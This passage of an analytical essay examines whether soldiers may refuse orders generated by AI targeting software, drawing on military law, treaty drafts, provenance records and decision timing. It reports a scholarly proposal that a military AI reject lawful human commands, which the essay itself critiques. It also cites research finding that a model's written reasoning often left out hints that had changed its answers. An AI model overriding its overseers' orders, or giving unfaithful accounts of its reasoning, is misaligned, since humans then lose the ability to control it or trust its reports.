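In the US armed forces, an instruction is binding because of who gave it. Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal law on military offences, makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. In wartime the maximum penalty is death. Article 92 extends the duty to standing regulations and to any other lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces" that the recipient has a duty to obey.

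The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the president's rules for military trials, also requires that the person giving an order have the authority to do so and that the order relate to military duty. Judges may infer that such an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Personal conscience does not excuse disobeying a lawful order.

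A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley tried this defence after the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. A court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 villagers, and the appeal judges held that anyone of ordinary sense would have known that an order to kill unresisting people was unlawful.

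German soldiers have more room to refuse orders than American soldiers do. Germany's Soldiers Act requires them to carry out orders promptly and to the best of their ability, but they may ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must refuse one that would make them commit a crime. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast this with the American rule, under which a soldier may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful.

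### Can software issue an order?

Read literally, neither country's law allows software to give a military order. Software is not a member of the armed forces, and Germany's military criminal code defines an order as an instruction that a military superior gives a subordinate and expects to be obeyed. A soldier who ignored a task that no human had authorised would probably not have disobeyed an order.

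Software can still convey a commander's order. Under the US manual, an order's form and means of delivery do not matter as long as the recipient can understand it. A commander can also order a unit to carry out whatever tasks the software sends, which arguably makes each task the commander's own order, given in advance. A traffic light binds drivers similarly, because a public authority put it there. But the authority knows every signal the light can give, whereas a commander who lets software assign missions cannot know what it will send. The more discretion the software has, the less convincing it is to call the result the commander's order. No court appears to have decided where the limit lies.

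In US law, the position is probably as follows:

| How the instruction reaches the operator | Whose order it is | What declining it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends an action, and nobody has told the operator to follow it | Nobody's | Use of judgement, though neglecting a duty to engage the enemy is a separate offence |
| An officer passes the recommendation on as an order | The officer's | Disobedience, unless the order is unlawful |
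| A standing instruction requires crews to follow the software | The commander who issued the instruction | Failure to obey that commander |
| Software sends a task directly, with no authority behind it | Nobody's | Probably no disobedience |

Soldiers may not know whether an officer approved an order or the software sent it unprompted, because a voice in a headset can sound the same either way. To convict a soldier under Article 90, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the order came from a superior officer, but few soldiers under fire would risk their careers by refusing an order on that basis.

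A German soldier might also argue that taking orders from software violates human dignity, which would turn the Kantian objection that Sparrow and Henschke discuss into a legal claim. That claim would be hard to win if an officer had approved the order.

Grimal and Pollard also consider an AI that refuses a human's order. They propose that a future AI should keep checking the target and weighing expected civilian harm, and should reject even a lawful command if it detects human error, such as a decision driven by revenge. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects the pilot. The comparison also counts against their proposal because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. Somebody must be able to overrule a machine that wrongly refuses an order, and that person would face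 the same problems of time and evidence as any other operator.

### Orders that are lawful on their face but rest on a false fact

The duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order depends on the recipient being able to see that the order is unlawful. Calley could see that the villagers were not resisting, but a wrong target label hides the illegality. An order to strike the building in Minab would have looked like an order to attack a naval facility, and the recipient could not have learned about the school from its wording. The broader German exceptions would not have helped much either, since attacking an enemy base serves an official purpose.

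Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Anyone who can stop the attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

Article 57 therefore gives a commander a legal reason to question the software before a strike. It gives a weaker one to a gunner at the end of the chain, who may have had no part in the planning and can act only on an error that has become apparent. A vague suspicion that the database is out of date would probably not be enough.

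The law also judges attackers by what they reasonably believed at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge of devastating northern Norway without military necessity. He had wrongly believed Soviet troops were close behind him, and the judges accepted that the situation had looked that way. This standard is fair to commanders, who always work with incomplete information, but it means the law can also protect people who act on false information from a computer, provided it was reasonable to rely on the computer.

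### What doctrine gives the operator

Rules of engagement are directives on when a military may use force. They mostly grant permission, so an operator who holds fire ordinarily breaks no rule. Self-defence is an exception, because the US standing rules give unit commanders both a right and an obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A crew that sees the symbol for an incoming missile may therefore feel bound to fire, even though the rules leave the crew to judge whether the threat is real.

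In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual so that commanders must presume a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. This presumption supports an operator in refusing an order when an entry is blank or reports conflict, but it offers less support when the system labels the target as military with high confidence, because the label is itself information that the target is military.

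The US Navy has long let subordinates act unless a superior objects, a practice called command by negation. A captain reports an intention, often with the abbreviation UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed"), and goes ahead if nobody intervenes. In this reference's terms, it is veto control between people. *Vincennes* followed this pattern when it reported that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior who received the message knew little beyond what the ship had reported, so silence from headquarters did not independently confirm the aircraft's identity.

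Letting a subordinate act unless a superior objects works well when the subordinate is a trained captain who can see more than the admiral can. If software takes the captain's place, the human superior has to notice a bad decision in time to object, and can't assume that a competent person made the decision. The practice also helps a cautious officer, who can report "holding fire unless otherwise directed" and leave it to a superior to object.

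Mission command, the US Army's preferred approach, gives subordinates similar latitude. Commanders explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. If circumstances change, subordinates may depart from an order's wording to serve its purpose, and should tell their superior. A battery told to protect an airfield's traffic could reasonably decline a task that would put that traffic at risk. A bare instruction to engage track 4131 gives the battery no purpose on which to base such a decision.

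In *Obedience to Authority in the modern military*, published by NRDC-ITA, a NATO corps headquarters in Italy, Lieutenant Colonel Gennaro Balzano infers from Milgram's experiments that commands allowing this latitude must accept less obedience. That is a big inference to draw from laboratory experiments in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks. Balzano also suggests that people may obey less readily when a leader often leaves staff to issue the orders. If so, the same might be true when leaders leave it to software.

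### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, last revised it in January 2023. The revised policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". People who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*).

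The directive's wording concerns what a weapon's design must allow, and "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so a system that acts unless a human vetoes it can comply. The directive does not give individual operators a right to refuse. It applies to weapon systems, which generally excludes software like Maven that recommends targets for other weapons to hit.

That could change. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Just Security thought tighter definitions would be enough, and in July described the update as still pending. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public, so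 the 2023 wording is the latest available.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The exemption would probably cover Patriot and Aegis during missile defense, when their crews made most of the errors described earlier. Five seconds is also very little time to check anything. The Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions would have spent four times the required minimum.

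### Automation bias in international texts

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Its signatories agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The commitment covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Training alone may not achieve much, however, since it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission among the students in Skitka's study.

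Talks on a possible treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, calls on states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An earlier version from May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, used the wording "detect, correct or mitigate". Dropping "detect" weakens the text, because a state that never measures the bias cannot know whether it has prevented any.

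The draft's scope is also odd because it excludes systems that can only make recommendations, even though automation bias matters most where an operator approves what a computer recommends. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Patriot arguably falls within this definition even when its crew must approve each shot, because it can operate automatically.

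Under other clauses in the draft, states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and that operators have displays they can understand. No clause gives operators a right to refuse an order or protects those who do.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the automation-bias paragraph in March 2026, when it was still in the draft. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The earlier draft is therefore an unreliable guide to what states agreed.

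The dispute extended to word order. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The expert group's chairman later referred to "control and human judgment", which does not make clear that the control must be human. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

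On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major powers including the United States and Russia, while *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia. The convention works by consensus, so the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted as supporting or open to a binding instrument could not outvote the opponents. Until at least 2028, operators will have to rely on national law and their own commanders for any protection.

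### Who should take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light made it appear that a stuck-open valve had closed. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice at hand-flying in those conditions had to take over. In both cases, public attention focused heavily on human error.

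The military record only partly fits Elish's argument. Nobody received a lasting punishment for the F/A-18 or *Vincennes* shootdowns, and the captain the Navy removed from *Gettysburg* had much more authority than the operators in Elish's cases. The Navy's short public summary of the *Gettysburg* investigation is closer to what Elish describes, because it left out the faulty IFF.

There is a strong argument for keeping responsibility with people anyway. If commanders could blame the software, they would have less reason to test it, staff it properly or switch it off, and victims would have nobody to hold to account. The UN draft therefore rules out transferring responsibility to machines and requires a responsible chain of human command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that this responsibility means little unless people also have meaningful control over the weapon.

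Criminal law assigns responsibility in only some of these cases. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a version of which appears in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But software cannot commit a crime, and a crew that honestly mistakes an airliner for a fighter has generally not committed a war crime. Without an underlying crime, the commander may not be liable under this doctrine. The commander could still face charges for neglecting their own duties, and the state can pay compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability.

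Elish's argument and the case for command responsibility are compatible if blame is assigned according to control. An officer who chose automatic mode, accepted the old database or set an impossible pace had more control over the error than the person who had 20 seconds to approve the result. The UN draft is consistent with this idea because it extends responsibility over the weapon's whole life cycle. To apply it, investigators would have to examine decisions made years before the shot, as Ding wants them to do for Patriot.

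### If the refusal proves wrong

US law gives little explicit protection to an operator who refuses a correct order because of an honest mistake. The operator could argue mistake of fact, a general defence in military trials, but it is uncertain how far that defence would help against the rule that subordinates disobey at their peril. Refusing to engage a real enemy can also lead to a charge of misbehaviour before the enemy, which can carry the death penalty. Prosecution would be unlikely if the error was sincere and lasted only a few seconds, but a commander can remove the operator or write a damaging evaluation without a trial. The military whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing, but it does not excuse them from carrying out the order in the meantime.

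Suppose that an operator considers only their own career. Let R be the penalty for refusing a correct order, W the penalty for obeying a wrong one, and p the chance that the order is wrong. Refusing is the safer choice only if p is greater than R ÷ (R + W). If R is ten times W, obeying is safer unless the operator is at least 91 per cent sure that the machine is wrong. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and most operators care about more than their careers. Still, an army that punishes refusal more heavily should expect its people to need more evidence before they refuse.

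Under Germany's military criminal code, a soldier who refuses an order because they wrongly believe that obeying would involve a crime is not punished for disobedience if they could not have avoided the mistake. This favours a soldier who checked the available data over one who didn't. The rule less clearly protects an operator who only suspects that a target is a friendly jet, although an operator with a few seconds to decide can usually do no more than suspect.

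German courts have also protected refusal on grounds of conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him in 2005. Pfaff had time to explain himself and nobody's life depended on an immediate answer, so his case gives a missile crew limited assurance that their refusal would be protected.

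A commander can protect that crew more directly by ordering it to hold fire in stated circumstances, such as when a supposed missile is flying at an aircraft's speed. An operator who then held fire would be following orders, even if the track turned out to be hostile.

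## What an order must carry so that it can be checked

If a crew has orders to hold fire when a supposed missile is flying at an aircraft's speed, the crew must be able to see how fast it is flying. Most other grounds for refusing a machine-generated order also depend on facts the operator may never receive.

Three of the failures described earlier happened partly because an order did not include a fact that someone elsewhere in the same armed forces knew. The target entry for the school at Minab was years out of date, the officers preparing to board a Chinese ship did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo, and the crew of *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF was failing. These failures suggest what should go into an output's provenance, which is the record of its sources, their dates, each processing step and who approved it.

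### Six things to record

The example entries below are invented.

| What the record lists | Example entry | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, and when someone last confirmed it | "Satellite image from 2019, no look at the site since" | An old entry, as at Minab |
| Each step that software carried out, and the version | "Chatbot identified the cargo; nobody compared this with the manifest" | A machine's guess in the format of an analyst's report |
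| Confidence, and how the developers calibrated it | "90%, from 400 test images, none with dust" | A confident label in untested conditions |
| Sensors known to be faulty | "IFF missed 4 of 9 known friendly aircraft today" | A silent friendly jet, as near *Gettysburg* |
| Contrary evidence, and where anyone looked for it | "Analyst's note: this site has changed" | A warning in a separate database |
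| The person whose authority the order carries | "Approved by the battalion commander, 02:14" | A task that no officer approved |

Operators need to know when someone last compared the target's entry with fresh evidence from the site itself. A "last reviewed" date may not tell them this. After the repeated reviews of the building at Minab, such a date could have looked reassuringly recent. The Decoder reports that US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Each kind of target needs its own expiry period, because a runway stays in place for decades while a mobile launcher can leave within the hour.

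"No contrary evidence" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a search found nothing or that nobody searched. At least two intelligence databases have never had a link to the official target database, so a search of the official one would miss anything they hold, as it would have missed the analyst's note about Minab. The record should therefore list the databases searched.

A confidence figure is well calibrated if about 90 in every 100 outputs marked "90 per cent" turn out to be right. Calibration measured in a test holds only in similar conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. A small test can also miss errors. Software that makes no mistakes in 20 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per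 cent confidence.

The same group wants Congress to require a standard "model card" for each AI system before the Pentagon buys it. The card would list the system's tests, training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. It would describe the software in general, so a crew couldn't learn from it that the image used for tonight's order is three years old. But the record for each order could be shorter, because it could give the software's version and refer to the card for the rest.

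### Following an output back to its sources

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has had a general format for provenance since 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document or an image. An activity uses entities and produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

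In the case of the Chinese ship, the intelligence about the cargo manifest would be an entity. The chatbot session would be an activity that used it and produced a statement about the cargo. Formatting would be a second activity, which turned the statement into a report. A reader could follow the links back from the report and find a chatbot between the report and the manifest. The format can also show that one agent acted on behalf of another, who keeps some of the responsibility. An order could use this link to connect a task issued by software to the officer on whose behalf the software acted.

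PROV distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. A log can record that a chatbot opened the manifest without showing that its claim came from there. Moreau and Missier do not specify how to establish a derivation. For a language model, a practical substitute is to link each factual claim to the passage meant to support it, so that an officer can check whether it does.

Asking the chatbot to explain its answer is a poor substitute for a log of the documents it retrieved. The explanation is more generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an officer cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is accurate. The software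 around the model can log the retrieved documents without relying on the model's account.

### What signatures and logs prove

To sign a message digitally, the sender's computer first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message, but not whether the message is true. If the analyst had signed the report about the Chinese ship, the signature would have been valid even though the report was wrong about the cargo.

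A digital signature could help a soldier who hears an instruction in a headset and can't tell whether an officer approved it. The soldier's equipment could check for the officer's signature and show the result. But an officer who approves 200 tasks with one click, without reading them, will still produce 200 valid signatures.

Tamper-evident logs protect the record after the event. Each new entry includes a hash of everything before it:

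hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Changing the fifth entry later would change the fifth hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of these hashes, so another headquarters or an inspector should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
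| PROV record | Nothing by itself; it sets out the claimed history so that others can check it | Whether the history is complete and correct |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact content | Whether the content is true, whether the signer read it, and whether someone stole the key |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed or removed entries since an outsider received the hash | Whether the entries were right, and whether anyone left something out |

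Knowing where data came from does not establish that it is true. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that fake videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* circulated online early in the Iran war. Central Command could refute them easily because it knew where its own ship was and what had happened to it. It has no such advantage with a video of a building in an enemy city. A military drone can sign its footage so that an analyst can detect later changes, but even signed footage can show a decoy, and most public material arrives unsigned.

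This complicates one of the remedies for Minab. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has added more open-source intelligence to its targeting process, but an enemy can plant such material, for example by posting pictures of a playground at a missile depot. Marking the material as unsigned and seeking confirmation from a source the enemy does not control is better than ignoring it, because wrongly dismissing evidence of a real school could do such great harm.

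### Two reports, or one report twice

Operators often gain confidence when a second report agrees with the first. How much they should gain depends on where the second report came from.

Suppose that the odds that a target is hostile are 1 to 20 before any report arrives. A report that calls it hostile is ten times as likely if the target really is hostile, say 80 per cent against 8 per cent. Each independent report therefore multiplies the odds by 10. After two, the odds are

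1/20 × 10 × 10 = 5, or 5 to 1,

which is a probability of 83 per cent. If both reports merely copy one source, the second adds nothing. The odds are then

1/20 × 10 = 1/2, or 1 to 2,

which is 33 per cent. The target is probably hostile in the first case and probably harmless in the second, although the operator sees two matching reports in both.

Operators may also be unsure whether the second report is a copy. Let c be the chance that it is. The second report then multiplies the odds by

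[c + (1 − c) × 0.8] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × 0.08].

| Chance that the second report is a copy | It multiplies the odds by | Probability that the target is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 83% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 45% |
| 100% | 1 | 33% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the second report was copied from the first removes about half of its multiplying effect. If the chance is one in two, the operator is not much better off than with one report.

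The screen should show the number of separate origins beside the number of reports, such as "2 reports, 1 origin: satellite image, 4 May". Software can count the origins by following each report's links back to a source that derives from nothing earlier, such as an image or an informant's statement. If two chains of links meet, the reports share an origin. If a chain breaks off, the screen should show "origin unknown", because treating the report as independent would give it too much weight. Comparing the reports' wording no longer helps much, because a language model can turn one source into two reports that share no sentences.

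Reports with separate origins can still be wrong for the same reason. A PROV record of the F/A-18 shootdown would have shown two origins, one for each Patriot radar, even if interference between the radars caused both reports. To catch this, engineers would have to list the faults that can affect several sensors at once, and the software would have to warn that reports from those sensors may be wrong together. Engineers can list only the faults they know about, but the Army already knew about Patriot's false tracks.

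A gunner needs to know whether two reports share a source, and an intelligence agency can show this without disclosing the source by giving both reports the same meaningless label. The label should change with each order, since someone who collected enough orders with the same label might identify the informant. If the reports come from different agencies, a system with access to both agencies' source records could compare them and return only "shared" or "separate". NATO's long-established grading scheme also conveys a report's quality without naming the source, using a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The gunner still has to trust whoever assigned the label and the grade, but an investigator with the right clearance can check them later.

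### What to show and what to store

A full record would overwhelm a crew in combat. People read about four words a second, so the crew that shot down the Tornado could have read about 240 words in the minute they had if they did nothing else. The system should store most of the record and show a few facts on the screen.

| | At the console, in seconds | Stored for a later inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Number of separate origins, and the age of the oldest essential one | The original data and every link in the chain |
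| Software | "Software label, no human check" | Version, settings, inputs and raw output |
| Confidence | A warning if conditions differ from the tests | Full test results |
| Sensors | Any fault that affects this track | Fault reports and repairs |
| Contrary evidence | The strongest item | Everything found, and where anyone searched |
| Authority | Name of the approving officer, or "none" | Signed approval and its time |

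The software that produced a label is poorly suited to choosing the strongest evidence against it, because whatever caused a wrong label may also cause the software to pick the wrong evidence. In air defence, a fixed rule is probably safer. The display could always show speed and altitude next to the word "missile", and crews could practise with that layout. Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003 already had these data, but showed them on a separate read-out or page. An officer planning a strike has more time and can open the latest image of the site next to the one the entry was based on.

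More warnings will not necessarily help. Senior military officials had received the warnings that staff ignored before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources, cited by Common Dreams. If 600 of 1,000 entries carry an age warning, reviewers can't use the warning to decide which entries to check first. Software could instead recalculate each recommendation without its old evidence and highlight those that would change. The Minab recommendation would probably still have been highlighted, because the case for the strike seems to have rested on an old classification.

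Explanations did little to protect the clinicians from a biased AI, and a long list of sources might make a bad order look well researched without helping the operator check it. The console should favour facts that could contradict the order over reasons that support it. This recommendation is a sensible inference from the experiments, but they did not test it on weapon crews.

The stored part is for later investigation and can be as long as storage allows. With older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, engineers can in principle trace the fixed rules that led from an input to an output. They can't do this with software that learns its rules from data, so investigators need the exact version and inputs to run it again. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different output. The log should therefore also keep the random settings and the original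 output.

The record should also capture what the operators saw and opened, including senior officers, whose button presses were missing from the *Vincennes* tapes. If a recorder stops, as the Patriot battalion's did in 2003, the system should give a separate warning, preferably before any weapons are fired.

### Official rules, and whether anyone follows them

Official commitments to traceability are easier to find than evidence of compliance. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principle that its AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a similar principle, "explainability and traceability", which the alliance kept in its 2024 revision. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 but does not appear to have explained publicly how that system meets the principle. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for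 high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

Intelligence reports have stricter rules. US directive ICD 206 requires analysts to cite and describe the sources behind finished reports. It is not public whether the report on the Chinese ship fell under it.

In May 2025, US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued more specific technical advice in joint guidance on the data that organisations use to train and operate AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends provenance tracking and digital signatures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds detailed records of how an organisation obtained and changed its data, and signed, append-only ledgers. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* mentions hashes to protect data in storage and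 in transit. These measures cover much of what an order's record would need, but they are advisory and concern the data that goes into a system more than the orders it produces.

The US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, covering performance, testing and development documentation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. Congress set no performance thresholds. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful targeting tool used by a small staff. The presidential memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 also gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its procurement so that it can adopt the newest models quickly. New models may therefore be in use long before anyone assesses them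 under the framework.

Another part of the act requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate how their AI performs, including its transparency and accountability, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. These evaluations could supply the calibration figures for an order's record, but they would not show where a particular claim came from.

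The best public evidence of improvement comes from the dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that the software can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence but cannot correct the military's official databases. An analyst may therefore see an accurate warning in Maven while the old entry remains in the database for the next user. No public audit shows how often the new flags appear, how many are right or what staff do about them.

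The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends targets or helps plan operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. An amendment in the committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) would start a pilot programme to test commercial tools that verify that a human authorised a consequential action and identify that person.

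U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closest to requiring a record for each order. Before the Pentagon could use AI to support lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm that it keeps logs good enough for investigations. The Pentagon would also have to identify an accountable human decision-maker or chain of decision-makers, with access to the information needed to understand the basis for significant outputs "to the extent technically feasible". A supplier could argue that explaining the inner workings of a large neural network isn't feasible, but it would be much harder to argue this about providing the date of a photograph, the version of a program or a fault in a radar.

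## What an operator needs in order to stop or change an order

The date of a photograph or a warning about a faulty radar helps an operator only if they have time to read it and a control that stops the weapon. An armed force can test for both in exercises. It can also measure whether its operators make better decisions than the machine would alone, since they may not.

### How many seconds remain for judgement

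Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, and an interceptor has to meet it at least 6 km out. The missile takes 80 seconds to cover the 24 km to that point. The interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, so it needs about 7 of those seconds to get there. If the detection and firing steps take another 30, the crew has about 43 seconds to judge whether the track really is a missile.

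For a detection range R, an intercept range r, a missile speed v, an interceptor speed u and fixed steps lasting s seconds, the time left for judgement is

(R − r) ÷ v − r ÷ u − s.

| Missile speed | Time to cover 24 km | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 80 s | 43 s |
| 450 m/s | 53 s | 17 s |
| 600 m/s | 40 s | 3 s |
| 900 m/s | 27 s | None (10 s short) |

Real crews work with figures similar to these illustrative ones. In a television interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of the destroyer *Mason* said his crew could see Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles one to two minutes out. That left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide, so other steps evidently took up most of the warning time.

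A navy may be able to save time on those other steps. Against the missile flying at 600 metres per second, cutting them from 30 seconds to 15 would raise the time for judgement from 3 seconds to 18. Automating the tracking and launch preparations can therefore give a person longer to think, provided that commanders don't use the saved seconds to fire sooner. When several missiles arrive together, the crew has less time to judge each one. With four tracks to judge in 43 seconds, it has less than 11 seconds for each.

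It is harder to say how many seconds an operator needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a five-second minimum, arguing that people form almost no useful picture of a situation in under about 3 seconds and gain little after about 7. One of the two studies it cites tested people's awareness of traffic around an automated car. Seven seconds may be enough for that, but not for an operator who needs to ask another battery what its radar shows.

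A better requirement would be based on how long the checks take. Trainers could measure how long the slowest tenth of crews need to read a track's speed, repeat an IFF query or get an answer from headquarters. A check should count as a safeguard only if it fits the time available. A 25-second radio call would pass this test for the missile flying at 300 metres per second but fail it for one flying at 450.

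When there is no time to decide during an attack, people have to exercise their authority beforehand by choosing the system's mode, the zone in which it may fire and how long the permission lasts. For example, a commander could let a battery fire automatically for 20 minutes at tracks that come from one direction at more than 800 metres per second, and require consent for everything else. Tracks that fast leave crews no time to judge whether they are missiles or jets, but that judgement is less necessary because hardly any aircraft fly at such speeds.

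That rule would still fail if the radar measured the speed wrongly or displayed a missile that did not exist, as Hawley believes happened in the F/A-18 shootdown. Before relying on the rule, a unit could lock its launchers, have friendly aircraft fly their normal return routes, and count how many the system would have engaged.

### When a human check makes things worse

Suppose that a machine is wrong in a share e of its outputs. Its operator catches a share d of those errors, but also wrongly rejects a share a of the correct outputs. The total error rate is then

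e(1 − d) + (1 − e)a.

If a machine produces 1,000 outputs and 5 per cent are wrong, it makes 50 errors. An operator who catches 60 per cent of those errors lets 20 through. If the operator also rejects 10 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 95 errors. The total is then 115, compared with 50 without the operator.

The operator breaks even when a = ed ÷ (1 − e), which is 3.2 per cent here. Correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that wrongly rejecting even a small share of them can outweigh many caught errors.

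| Machine's errors (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs rejected (a) | Total error with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 19% |
| 5% | 75% | 20% | 20% |

The first three rows are invented. The last row uses rates measured in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, in which people searched for undersea threats using automatic cues. Participants accepted about 25 per cent of the invalid cues and rejected about 20 per cent of the valid ones. Although the researchers considered this decently calibrated, people with those rates would make about four times as many errors as the machine alone if it were wrong 5 per cent of the time. They would reduce errors only if the machine were wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time.

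The last row describes a risk and is not a forecast, because operators might reject fewer outputs from a better machine. Still, there is some reason to expect the problem to persist. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly to each mistake.

Sometimes the best policy is to keep the operator's hands off the controls. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch from a carrier. The Navy tells them not to touch the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

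The formula counts every error equally, which is seldom right for weapons. Suppose that every output is an order to fire, that wrongly firing does harm F, and that wrongly holding fire does harm H. The operator is worth having if

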